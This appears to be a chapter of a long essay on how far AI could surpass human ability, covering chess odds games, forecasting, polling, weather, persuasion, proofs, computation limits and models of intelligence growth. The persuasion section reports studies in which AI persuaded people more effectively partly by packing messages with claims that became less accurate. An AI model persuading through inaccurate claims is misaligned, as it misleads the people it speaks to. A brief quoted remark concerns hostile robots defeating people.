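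Another invention of this kind, or AI that speeds up AI research, would probably also show up more as faster progress than as a sudden jump at a release. Confirming such a change could take a long time. Epoch AI published its comparison of the eight shapes 19 months after the first reasoning models came out, so if a similar change began in November 2026, researchers might not be sure of it until mid-2028.

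## How much room particular tasks leave above human performance

Tasks differ in how much room they leave above human performance, so an AI that improves at a steady pace can pull far ahead of people on one task and stay barely ahead on another. Chess is the easiest case to measure, because people and programs have played each other for decades under fixed rules.

### Chess ratings and the perfect player

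The Elo formula turns the gap between two ratings into an expected score. If the stronger player is rated d points higher, the weaker player's average score per game, with a draw worth half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

Two players with equal ratings each score 0.5 points per game on average. A player rated 200 points below the opponent averages 0.24, and one rated 700 points below averages 0.017, or 1.7 points in a hundred games.

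Vinding uses these ratings to argue that people are already close to the ceiling. Beginners are rated about 300, more than 2,500 points below the best human, who is only some 700 points below the 3600 he cites for the perfect player. He adds that computers needed more than four decades, and about a million times more computing power, to get from beating a novice to beating the world champion.

Recent ratings of chess programs cast doubt on the estimate of 3600 but don't refute it. CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess programs, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 in May 2026. On a separate list for Fischer Random, a form of chess with the back-row pieces shuffled, it rated Stockfish 18 at 4103. But ratings are meaningful only among players who play one another, and the programs on these lists play other programs, not people. Adding 1,000 points to every rating on a list wouldn't change any of its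 predictions. The programs also run under modest conditions, since CCRL sets its time limits to match an Intel i7-4770K, a processor that went on sale in 2013 (Banks, 2026, *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*).

Draws make the ceiling even harder to interpret. Even a perfect player can't beat an opponent who makes no losing mistake. If the perfect player won one game in ten against today's best program and drew the rest, it would score 55 percent and have a rating only 35 points higher. It might understand chess far better than the program does, despite the small difference in rating.

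### Games without a queen

The best programs already take nearly every point from people at ordinary chess, so further improvement barely affects the score. Giving the person a head start lets the score reflect that improvement. Newman used such a handicap in Second Thoughts to argue that computers' lead is limited. He claimed that a computer could not beat the human champion if it started without its queen, and he compared the computer's advantage to that of an assault rifle over a musket.

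Volunteers have since built versions of Leela Chess Zero, a free neural-network program, for such games. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster, runs them on his home computers. His *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) describes their matches with Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) covers slower games, and its *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes an open contest on a chess website. In bullet chess each player has a minute or two for the whole game, in blitz a few minutes, and in classical chess an hour or more.

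| What Leela gave up | Speed | Opponent | Result for Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | Bullet | Nakamura | Drew the match |
| Knight | Blitz | Nakamura | Won 14 to 2 |
| Rook | Blitz | Nakamura | Won 9.5 to 4.5 |
| Rook | Blitz | Grandmasters from the world's top 50 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Queen, in return for a knight | Blitz | Jeffery Xiong, a leading grandmaster | Lost 14 to 20 |
| Rook | Classical | Players with an average rating of 2166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |

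Xiong was the only person to come out ahead in the open contest, though several other grandmasters tried. The first match in the table comes closest to Newman's test. In it, Nakamura could do no better than draw with a program that had no queen, though he is not the world champion and the match lasted only five games.

Newman is almost certainly right about slow games. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in classical chess a player rated about 2600 would break even against a program playing without a knight, and one rated about 2400 against a program playing without a rook. It values a knight at 3 units at the start of the game, a rook at 4 and a queen at 8. If each unit is worth 200 rating points, as the difference between the knight and rook estimates suggests, a player rated about 1600 would break even against a program playing without a queen. Two estimates are a weak basis for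 extrapolation, but a champion's rating is more than a thousand points higher than that. Kaufman says in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that at 78 he generally loses to the queenless program in blitz but generally beats it with more time.

The advantage therefore depends heavily on how long the person has to think. At rook odds, strong players performed about 600 points better in classical games than in blitz, though Leela moved at blitz speed in both. Even with the extra time, nobody in Jerusalem won a game with an accuracy below 97 percent, as measured by Stockfish. The losers made small mistakes in complicated positions, and rarely obvious blunders, until the extra rook no longer mattered.

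### Why perfect play is the wrong ceiling

Perfect play would not have produced these results. When a player starts without a queen, every move loses against the best replies, so perfect play gives no reason to prefer one move to another. To win, the player has to choose moves whose best replies people tend to miss.

Leela's developers train the odds versions on hundreds of thousands of games in which a strong network, short of a piece, plays against another network that imitates people. Chess programs usually play better when they examine more positions before each move, but *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that the earlier queen-odds version played best with a limit of only about 800. Beyond some point, the program finds how a strong opponent would refute each trick and stops trying tricks that would have worked on a person. The search method that gives the paper its name keeps treating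 the opponent as fallible. With 800 positions per move, it raised the program's score in test games at queen odds from 35 percent to 58 percent, a gain of about 160 rating points.

Kaufman (2025) explains in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* that the program has to assume rather weak play by its opponent, which probably causes some of its own blunders. Matthew Sadler, another grandmaster, finds that a program giving odds often has to accept an even worse position to create chances. He thinks keeping up the tension matters much more in such games than playing the best moves.

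In rock-paper-scissors, perfect play doesn't always get the best possible result. A player who chooses at random averages 50 percent against any opponent, counting a tie as half a win. But if the opponent plays rock half the time and the other two a quarter each, someone who always plays paper averages 62.5 percent. The gain comes from knowing something about the opponent. This knowledge hardly matters in ordinary chess, since a perfect player would already score about 98 percent against the best human. But in negotiation, business or war, one side often starts with fewer resources, and a good model of the other side's mistakes could help more than a flawless plan.

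### Small errors and large bets

Forecasting has a ceiling that no amount of thinking can raise. The average squared error of a set of forecasts is called the Brier score, and lower is better. If an event's true chance is p and a forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The first part is the irreducible error on which Narayanan and Kapoor base their prediction about geopolitical forecasting, and only the second part is the forecaster's fault. When the true chance of an event is 70 percent, the irreducible error is 0.21, and a forecast of 60 percent adds only 0.01.

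A difference of 0.01 can still be worth a lot. Suppose a market sells a ticket for 60 cents that pays a dollar if a candidate wins, and the true chance is 70 percent. The stake that makes money grow fastest in the long run is a quarter of whatever the bettor has. A win then multiplies the bettor's money by 7/6 and a loss multiplies it by 3/4. After 100 separate bets with the typical 70 wins, the bettor has

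(7/6)^70 × (3/4)^30 ≈ 8.7

times the original sum. Luck matters, and about one bettor in six would end up with a loss. Other traders would also notice and move the price. But the example shows that a task can have little headroom in accuracy and a great deal in profit.

Recent evidence weighs against Narayanan and Kapoor but doesn't settle the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench tests how well people and AI systems predict future events. In October 2025 the institute reported that superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts, still did better than the best language model, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 (lower is better). It projected that the models would catch up around the end of 2026. In 2026 an AI system also won a seasonal cup on the forecasting site Metaculus against human competitors.

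One forecasting tournament can't establish much. Suppose two forecasters answer 50 questions about events that each have a 70 percent chance of happening. One always says 70 percent and the other always says 60. The one who says 60 will get the better score more than one time in five. It would take over 300 such questions for the difference between their scores to be about twice the size of the noise. In a tournament with many forecasters, the winner has usually been lucky as well as skilled.

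AI could also catch up with superforecasters without contradicting the prediction, since Narayanan and Kapoor expect trained people to be close to the limit. To refute the prediction, AI would have to beat teams of trained people using simple software by a clear margin over many questions. An AI that forecasts as well as the best people for a few cents per question would still change how companies and governments plan.

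### Data that nobody has

Some forecasting errors remain even with an enormous sample, such as those that arise when data are missing for a reason rather than at random. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, doubt that today's kind of AI will handle this problem better than people do.

Election polls are a clear example. In a US poll from May 2024, 54.4 percent of those who answered supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4 percent of the people contacted answered at all. Without assumptions about the rest, Trump's support could have been anywhere from 0.7 percent, if none of them supported him, to 99.4 percent, if all of them did. A poll ten times as large with the same response rate would leave the range just as wide.

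Pollsters avoid this by assuming that people who don't answer think like similar people who do. That gives a single figure, but there is little reason to believe it. A weaker assumption is more credible but less useful, because it gives only a range. If support for Trump differed by at most five percentage points between the two groups, his overall support was between about 49.5 and 59.3 percent, so he may not have had a majority.

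Medicine has the same problem, because nobody can observe how a patient would have done on a different drug. Suppose half of all patients choose a drug and 80 percent of them recover. If everyone took it, the recovery rate could be between 40 and 90 percent, because anywhere from none to all of the other half might recover. A trial that assigns the drug at random removes most of this uncertainty, although some patients drop out or don't take their assigned treatment.

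The ceiling can also fall over time. The response rate for the main household survey behind US employment figures was 67 percent in July 2025, down from close to 90 percent a decade earlier. Since the people who didn't respond could all have answered a yes-or-no question the same way, the possible share of yes answers now spans 33 percentage points, up from a little over 10. Today's analysts would need to be better than their predecessors to reach equally reliable conclusions.

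Dominitz and Manski are right that a larger sample of the same kind doesn't help, and that published methods in machine learning mostly make the same convenient assumption as pollsters. Their doubts about AI are less convincing, because they mainly review those methods, which shows how engineers fill gaps in data tables but not how well an AI could reason about why the data are missing. They acknowledge that other types of data, such as tax records or follow-up interviews with people who ignored the poll, can shrink the range. An AI that could carry out thousands of such interviews cheaply might do much better than a pollster, even without a better method of inference. They also accept that a future form of AI may find an approach that nobody can yet imagine.

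### How far ahead anyone can see the weather

The atmosphere is a chaotic system. If errors in measuring it double every 1.5 days, a forecast whose starting error is ten times smaller stays useful for

1.5 × log₂(10) ≈ 5

days longer. Another tenfold improvement adds another five days. Each extension takes far better instruments than the last, so the cost of measurement would limit forecasts long before it became impossible to improve them.

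The true limit may be stricter. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in large ones, such as storm systems. As measurements improve to capture smaller features, each improvement therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first improvement adds five days and each later one adds half as much as the one before, all of them together can never add more than ten days. Meteorologists have long put the limit for detailed forecasts at about two weeks.

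Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenged that figure in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*. They used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind program that learned to predict the weather from past records. For forecasts throughout 2020, they adjusted the starting conditions until GraphCast's predictions matched the weather that followed. This cut the average error at ten days by 86 percent, and the forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days.

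Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting conditions required knowing the later weather. Some of the adjustments may also have compensated for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim put the same starting conditions into a different program, Pangu-Weather, error fell by only 21 percent at most, at about four days. This suggests that part of the improvement came from a more accurate description of the atmosphere, but probably a minor part.

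Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that Pangu-Weather doesn't reproduce the very fast growth of tiny errors. A simulated atmosphere that lacks this growth will seem predictable for longer than the real one. So the study above is a good reason to question the two-week limit, but it doesn't establish a new one. Even if 30-day forecasts are possible, better reasoning won't deliver them unless someone can also work out the starting conditions in time.

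### Persuading people

Persuasion seems to leave room above human performance, even though humans have spent their whole history trying to change one another's minds. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters. The systems were also nearly three times as effective at raising donations of real money as professional canvassers, whose job is to win support or money for a cause.

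These are strong opponents, and donations are better evidence than survey answers because people can easily claim to have changed their minds when they haven't. But a ratio is a poor measure of how much room for improvement remains. If a canvasser persuades 2 people in 100 to give and an AI persuades 6, the AI is three times as effective but still fails to persuade the other 94.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The donation result doesn't directly contradict this prediction, because many people are glad to have made a small gift to charity even though it costs them money. It does count against the broader idea that people are near the limit of persuasion. A direct test of the prediction would need requests that listeners would regret agreeing to.

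Earlier work suggests that the advantage comes from how many factual claims an AI can produce quickly. In a study of nearly 77,000 people that *Science* published in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with AI changed political opinions most when the AI packed its messages with such claims. Even a good human debater can't recall dozens of relevant figures within seconds on whatever subject comes up. The study also found that methods that made the AI more persuasive often made its claims less accurate, so part of the measured advantage may disappear if the persuader has to tell the truth or listeners have time to check.

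### Proofs that people can check

Mathematics has no irreducible error of the kind that limits forecasts. The correctness of a proof doesn't depend on chance, and it can be checked without waiting for an event such as an election or a storm.

In January 2026, AI systems solved number 728 on a well-known list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with little human help. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A reader still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem, but doesn't have to trust the system that found the proof.

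AI's disproof of the Jacobian conjecture later in the year is easy to check for a different reason. The conjecture is about formulas that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. Roughly, it claims that if such formulas stretch space by the same amount everywhere, similar formulas can always reverse them. One counterexample is enough to disprove this. The formulas must stretch space equally everywhere and also turn two different lists into the same result, which makes it impossible to recover the original list from the result. Ordinary algebra software can confirm both properties.

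Both results show that AI can now find things that many capable people had looked for and missed. They don't show how much further it can go, because mathematicians can't say how many important theorems remain within reach. Both also come from the part of mathematics that is easiest to check. A proof of several hundred pages in ordinary prose may take referees months to check, and a mistake can go unnoticed for years.

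### Learning from the machine

People can know that a result is right without understanding why. Terence Tao used AI to help him understand the disproof of the Jacobian conjecture. If AI can explain such results in a way people understand, people soon learn what machines discover, and human performance rises. Otherwise, people can use the results but fall further behind machines in finding new ones.

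Lisa Schut and colleagues tested this with chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers searched its network for patterns of activity that corresponded to ideas about play. They kept the ideas that were uncommon in human games and that another program could learn from a few examples, then chose positions to illustrate each one.

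In one study, four leading grandmasters chose moves in a set of chess positions, studied AlphaZero's choices in them, and then tried new positions based on the same ideas. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. So even top players of a game that people have studied for centuries can learn something from a program trained by playing against itself.

The experiment included only four players, though, and some of their improvement may have come from practice with an unusual kind of puzzle. The researchers also selected ideas that a student could learn, so the experiment can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is learnable. Choosing better moves in a few positions is much easier than playing at AlphaZero's level. The results support Deutsch's claim that people can understand what machines discover, but they don't show whether people can do so at a useful speed.

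The odds games are a second example. The Leela Chess Zero project reports that Xiong lost more games than he won on his first day of the open contest, then improved enough to finish ahead. He said that earlier fast games against the program playing without a queen had helped. He needed a better sense of what the program would play, but he didn't need a full account of how it works.

### Which tasks leave the most room

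How much room a task leaves above human performance depends most on whether the facts that settle the answer are available. A chess player can see the whole board and a mathematician can write down every assumption, but a pollster doesn't know the opinions of people who won't answer. When the facts are missing, extra intelligence helps mainly by finding a way to get them.

For a task to leave room above human performance, people must also be unable to work through the facts they have. One way to test this is to give experts more time. Strong chess players gain hundreds of rating points when a game lasts hours instead of minutes, so their fast games clearly fall short of the best possible play. If a week of extra thought doesn't improve an expert's choices, the result is less conclusive, because the expert may have reached the ceiling or may be missing a pattern that no amount of human thought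 would reveal.

Being able to check answers easily helps AI improve quickly, as the training of reasoning models shows, but it doesn't create room above human performance. Noughts and crosses is very easy to check and has no such room. Long-term economic policy may have plenty, but it is hard to check because a government could wait twenty years to learn whether its choice was right, and even then it wouldn't know what the alternative would have done.

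A small lead in judgement matters more when it can be used repeatedly. A slightly better probability rarely changes anything in a single forecast. But in a market, a lawsuit or a long game, the side with better judgement can benefit from it over many decisions, and each mistake hurts the other side. On such tasks AI could win most of the rewards even if its individual decisions were only a little better than a person's.

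By these standards, designing computer chips should leave a lot of room. Engineers know the rules a circuit must follow, there are far too many possible layouts for people to compare, and simulations can test any one of them. Predicting a close election a year ahead should leave much less room, because much of what will decide it hasn't happened yet.

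## Limits set by computation, physics and optimal reasoning

The room for improvement on a task depends on the task's facts and rules, but some limits apply to any mind at any task. No mind can learn more from a piece of evidence than the evidence contains, and every calculation takes time and energy. Mathematicians and physicists have worked out several of these limits exactly. Most of them are so far above human ability that they give little guidance about where AI will stop improving.

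### The best possible learner

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, one of the first AI researchers, described an ideal way to predict data, now called Solomonoff induction. It starts with every possible computer program as a guess about what produces the data. Each extra bit (a 0 or 1) in a program halves its weight, so shorter programs count for more. When new data arrive, the method discards every program that predicted them incorrectly, then makes the prediction with the most total weight among the remaining programs.

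It is possible to prove that this method can't make many mistakes. Suppose the data are a string of 0s and 1s, and the shortest program that generates them has K bits. That program starts with a weight of 2^(−K), and in a suitable programming language all the weights together add up to no more than 1. Whenever a prediction fails, at least half of the remaining weight disappears with the discarded programs, so after m mistakes the total is at most 2^(−m). But the correct program always remains, so the total can't fall below 2^(−K). Therefore

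number of mistakes ≤ K.

The binary digits of pi look random. If the shortest program that generates them is 1,000 bits long (about 125 typed characters), the method makes at most 1,000 mistakes in predicting trillions of digits. A person who didn't recognise the number would guess wrong about half the time, however many digits they saw.

In 1978 Solomonoff published a similar result for data that are partly random. It covers only the avoidable part of the squared error, (p − q)², where p is the true chance and q the forecast. If a program of K bits can calculate the true probabilities, the expected total of this part, over every prediction the method ever makes, is at most

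(ln 2 / 2) × K, or about 0.35 K.

For a 1,000-bit program and a million predictions, the avoidable error averages no more than 0.00035 per prediction.

Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, uses these predictions to make decisions. For each possible course of action, it calculates the reward that each remaining program predicts and takes the weighted average. It then takes the first step of the best course and repeats the calculation. It explores only when it expects what it might learn to increase its total reward. Genewein and colleagues treat AIXI as the top of the scale of machine intelligence because no other agent has a higher expected reward, averaged across all the environments a computer could simulate, with simpler environments given more weight.

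### How far this supports Chollet

Chollet compares intelligence to a ball that can become only so round. Solomonoff's results partly support him because they prove that learning from evidence has an optimum, but they don't show that people are close to it. A person soon predicts a string that repeats 0, 1, 1 as well as an optimal learner does, but most people would never match that learner on the digits of pi.

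The length K also depends on the programming language. A program written in one language can always run in another with an added interpreter, which translates it. If the interpreter takes 10,000 bits, a pattern that needs 1,000 bits in one language may need up to 11,000 in another. This difference hardly matters with endless data, but a person sees only a limited amount in a lifetime. Someone who made 5,000 mistakes while learning the pattern would look wasteful compared with the limit from the first language and excellent compared with the limit from the second.

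AIXI is best only on average. Genewein and colleagues point out that a more specialised method can beat it on a particular set of tests. Evolution shaped human brains for life on Earth, so a baby may well learn to recognise faces from fewer examples than an AIXI that starts with no knowledge of the world.

The biggest gap in the comparison is that Solomonoff's limit measures how much evidence a predictor needs, but not how much calculation. Suppose someone encrypts a long row of zeros with a secret 256-bit key. A short program that contains the key can reproduce the result, so the ideal method would soon predict it almost perfectly. A real machine that tried every key might need about 10^77 attempts. A mind could therefore be far below Solomonoff's limit and still be as good as any mind that runs on a real computer. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes Chollet's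 measure as capability per unit of input, and suggests that computing power could count as an input alongside data. An optimum that included computing power would be more useful, but nobody has calculated it.

### Why nobody can run the ideal

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly. A program that has printed nothing new for a year may be stuck forever, or it may be about to print the next digit. The weight given to each prediction depends on which is true, and no computer can always determine that.

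Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always tell whether a given program will ever stop. If someone wrote a checker that claimed to do this, someone else could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about that program. Questions of this kind are called undecidable, meaning that no single method answers all of them correctly.

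This limit also applies to people if a computer could in principle simulate a brain. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks that consciousness may depend on physics that no computer can reproduce, but few scientists agree with him. Many individual cases are still easy to decide, such as whether a program whose only instruction is "stop" will stop.

Engineers can approximate the ideal by trying only short programs and stopping each after a fixed time, but this soon requires too much computation. There are about 10^30 strings of 100 bits. A computer that tested a billion billion of them a second would need about 40,000 years, and adding ten bits would increase that to about 40 million years. Better approximations exist, though Genewein and colleagues say these are still impractical. The scale that ranks AIXI highest is also uncomputable, so nobody can measure exactly how far below AIXI people rank.

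### Searches that double

Many problems that a computer could solve in principle would take far too long. In 3-SAT, for example, the task is to set switches on or off to meet a list of conditions, each involving at most three switches. Each added switch doubles the number of combinations. If a computer can try every combination of 50 switches in an hour, a machine a million times faster can do the same for only about 70, because twenty doublings are a factor of about a million. With the best known methods, each added switch multiplies the work by only about 1.3, so a machine a million times faster can handle about 50 more switches in the same time.

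3-SAT is NP-hard, which means a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most researchers believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a stronger claim, the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that the work in 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of switches. According to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), hundreds of studies relied on it. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved it. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* (2026) reports that OpenAI had checked its proof in Lean, and that the outside experts who agreed to examine it warned that their involvement was not a certification.

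In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) accept the disproofs but find that little else has to change. The new methods are only slightly faster than exponential. A conjecture from 1990 still stands, and it implies that no method can reduce the work to 2^(n^0.9) steps for n switches, or even to 2^(n^0.99). For a thousand switches, even 2^(n^0.9) would be about 2^501 steps.

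The new methods also make no difference on problems of any size that people could use. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculates that methods built like Anthropic's can't beat older ones on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 switches. The observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. OpenAI's published method needs even larger problems to beat the older ones. The paper is a single-author preprint written with Anthropic's models, but the conclusion would hold even if its figure were too high by an enormous factor.

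### Ways around the worst case

Some writers conclude from such problems that AI can't get far ahead of people. The essayist Gwern summarizes their argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. They claim that most important tasks are of this hard kind, so even the best mind can solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals and gains little by doing so. Naam, whom Gwern quotes, gives chemistry as an example. Computers do trillions of times more work per dollar than in the 1950s, but simulating molecules is still hard because the work grows so fast with their size.

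Gwern replies that the proofs of difficulty mostly concern exact answers to the worst possible cases. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is NP-hard, yet researchers have found the exact shortest route for a case with 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474 percent of the shortest possible length. Chemists also use approximations, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without calculating their exact physics.

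One can often change the problem instead. For example, warehouse owners paint lines on the floor so that robots don't need to find their way as people do. A barrier may also rest on a belief that turns out to be false. This happened to the exponential time hypothesis after Gwern had listed the possibility.

But good approximations also limit what greater intelligence can add. A superintelligence could shorten that world tour, which people found with ordinary computers, by at most 0.0474 percent. AI will gain more where existing methods are poor and better ones are possible.

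Approximation doesn't always work, either. Suppose every condition in a 3-SAT problem involves three different switches. Setting each switch by coin toss meets seven eighths of the conditions on average. The computer scientist Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that no fast method can guarantee noticeably more, even when it is possible to meet them all, unless NP-hard problems have fast solutions. His result concerns the worst case, but designers of codes make the typical case hard as well. If the only way to break a code is to try every key, a machine a million times faster can handle keys only 20 bits longer.

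Even then, an attacker can look for another way in. Gwern describes how documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the US National Security Agency intercepted computers in the mail, tapped cables and stole keys. Mathematical difficulty was often one of the least important factors in a system's security.

Gwern's comparison with animals is more persuasive as a reply to the claim that small advantages must have small results. A mouse has about 71 million nerve cells, a cat 760 million and a person 86 billion. Each added cell probably brought less than the one before, but people still went to the moon and drove many other species to extinction. Culture explains much of this, so we can't tell from cell counts alone how much brains contributed. Still, the comparison shows that a lead can become large despite diminishing returns.

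People can use fast computers too, so computational complexity limits a person with a laptop much as it limits an AI. The AI's advantage would have to come from better rules of thumb. Gwern quotes Scott Aaronson making this point about hostile robots, which would need only imperfect methods that were better than ours to defeat people, not a fast way to solve every NP problem.

### Energy and the speed of light

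In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer must release a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases a bit. The minimum is

E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^(−21) joules, so one joule can erase about 3 × 10^20 bits.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, turns this into a limit on arithmetic in its note *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025). If each arithmetic operation erases about ten bits, one joule is enough for at most 3 × 10^19 operations. Today's chips perform about 10^13 operations per joule, which leaves room for a roughly three-millionfold improvement. The note estimates that a lifetime of human learning takes 10^24 operations. If a 20-watt brain does this over 30 years, it performs about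 5 × 10^13 operations per joule. By these rough figures, brains and chips are similarly efficient, and both are at least hundreds of thousands of times below the limit.

Machines might pass that limit, because it applies only to steps that erase information. Engineers could in principle build reversible computers, which keep enough information to run every step backwards, though nobody has made a practical one.

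The speed of light limits how large a fast mind can be. The fastest nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second, so they take about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time, so a machine that wide could send signals from one side to the other as quickly as a brain does.

A mind that thought a million times faster than a human would have to fit within about half a metre to keep the human brain's balance between thinking and waiting for signals. If its parts were on opposite sides of the Earth, a signal between them would take at least 67 milliseconds, which would feel to it like 18 hours. Such a system would work more like a group of separate thinkers exchanging letters than like one mind. The speed of light therefore allows a mind to be faster or larger than a brain, but it forces designers to choose between extreme speed and extreme size.

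### Forethought's estimate

Forethought uses effective compute to estimate how far AI could advance before physical limits stopped it. It considers software, chip design and the number of chips separately, and leaves out laws, costs and other human obstacles.

| Source of growth | Estimated room | How Forethought gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 10^12 times, with a range from 10^9 to 10^15 | compares AI training with human learning, then allows for better data and better algorithms than the brain's |
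| Chip design | about 200 times with current technology, about 10^6 near Landauer's limit | compares operations per joule |
| Chip production on Earth | about 300,000 times | gives AI a 100 times larger share of electricity and the economy 3,000 times more energy |
| Chip production in space | a further 10^9 times | captures all the Sun's energy |

Software alone could multiply effective compute by about 10^12. Adding better chips would raise the multiple to 10^18, adding far more chips on Earth would raise it to 10^23, and using all the Sun's energy would raise it to 10^32. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute has recently grown tenfold a year. At that rate, it would reach the Earth-based limit in 23 years.

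The software figure is the most important and the weakest. In March 2025, before GPT-6 existed, Forethought assumed that training it would take 10^29 operations, each about as useful as one in a brain. Human learning takes 10^24 operations, so it would be 100,000 times more efficient than training GPT-6. If GPT-6 needed only 10^27 operations, the whole range would fall to between 10^7 and 10^13.

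Estimates of how much computing a brain does also vary by several orders of magnitude. The comparison ignores evolution too, which gave people brains that were already good at learning. An AI may have to get that head start from its training, so human learning may look more efficient than it is. Better data and algorithms then add a factor of 10^4 to 10^10, a range based largely on judgement.

Assuming ten erased bits per operation is also optimistic. A conventional circuit that multiplies two eight-bit numbers has a few hundred logic gates, most of which discard information. If it erased 300 bits instead of ten, the limit for chips would be thirty times lower. The figure for energy on Earth is physically possible but extreme. The world uses about 20 terawatts, and 3,000 times that would be more than half of the sunlight that reaches the ground.

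Forethought calls its work a rough note and says it has limited confidence in the method. Even if several of the figures are a thousand times too high, there would still be a great deal of room for growth. But ability may not grow in proportion to effective compute. If a task's search space doubles with each added element and no shortcut exists, 10^23 times the computing power handles only about 76 more elements. Using all the Sun's energy would raise that to about 106.

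### What could stop AI near the human level

Genewein and colleagues list six theoretical limits on any superintelligence. The table summarises them, but the last column is not theirs.

| Limit | Example | Could it bind near the human level? |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | energy per erased bit, the speed of light | No, brains are far below these limits |
| Real time | a clinical trial takes months, however clever the scientists | Yes, where no simulation is good enough |
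| Handling matter | a chip factory takes years to build | Yes, for how quickly plans become results |
| Missing or imprecise information | voters who won't answer polls, small errors in weather measurements | Yes, on some tasks |
| Complexity | the exact best route through many cities | Yes, where people's methods already come close to the best answer |
| Logic | no program can tell whether every program will stop | Yes, but it holds people back just as much |

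The paper concedes that these limits don't settle whether a superintelligence could do particular things, such as cure ageing. No known law of physics forbids it, but nobody knows how many slow experiments it would take.

Ord sorts the limits on intelligence by what would have to change to raise them. Even an optimal reasoner would need experiments, and could still lose a game that began with too great a disadvantage. A given amount of energy and matter can support only a limited amount of intelligence, and our solar system has just one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars. The best possible silicon chip might be much worse than another kind of computer, and the best possible neural network much worse than another kind of program. Training data may lack knowledge that nobody has put into words. An AI that improves itself might stop improving early because of a weakness in its original design.

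Silicon chips are relatively close to their limit. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* reports that, by some measures, progress in chips has already stalled or will soon reach physical limits. But by Forethought's rough figures, chips already match brains in efficiency, and companies can build more of them, so this limit is unlikely to stop AI at the human level.

Neural networks and their training data are more plausible obstacles. The abstraction barrier that Genewein and colleagues discuss would be one such limit. Ord adds that recent progress has relied heavily on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and that performance may level off on other tasks.

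The disproof of the exponential time hypothesis is evidence against such a ceiling in mathematics. Experts had relied on the hypothesis for 25 years, and at least one prominent researcher, Ryan Williams, had publicly doubted it without finding a disproof. The disproof is much weaker evidence against a ceiling in diplomacy or management, where no program can check the answer.

If AI levels off near the human level, it will be hard to tell at first whether it has reached a limit of intelligence or only a limit of one design. In the 1940s propeller aeroplanes stopped getting much faster, because propellers work badly near the speed of sound. More powerful engines barely helped, but within a few years jet and rocket aircraft were flying much faster.

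## Whether each gain makes the next one cheaper or dearer

Even if the limits on intelligence are far away, AI may never get near them, because each improvement could be smaller than the last. Gains of 10 points, 5, 2.5 and so on never total more than 20, whereas equal gains eventually pass any total. Chalmers considered a similar case of shrinking gains.

Gains can also shrink while their total grows without limit, but the growth can be very slow. If the first improvement adds 10 points, the second half as much as the first, the third a third as much as the first and so on, the first five gains are 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2 points. The total takes more than 12,000 improvements to reach 100 points.

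These series leave out time. Equal gains would change little if each took a century to find. For the jumps to repeat without slowing down, better AI has to speed up the search for the next improvement by at least as much as that search has become harder.

### A model of growth

Ord starts from the model that researchers commonly use for this question. The capability of AI, A, increases at the rate

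k × A^r,

where k sets the overall speed and r determines how much present capability helps further progress. When r is 1, doubling A also doubles the rate at which it increases, so every doubling takes the same time. This is exponential growth. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. When r is above 1, each doubling is quicker, and the times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. On a graph, the curve climbs towards a vertical line, called an asymptote.

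The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Each new doubling takes | Ten doublings take | Twenty doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15 percent longer than the last | 20 years | 101 years |
| 1 | the same time | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.2 | 13 percent less time than the last | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |

At r = 1.2, capability in the model becomes infinite after about 7.7 years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. He treats the asymptote as a sign that something outside the model must take over before then.

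The value of r comes from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In it, technology A improves at the rate

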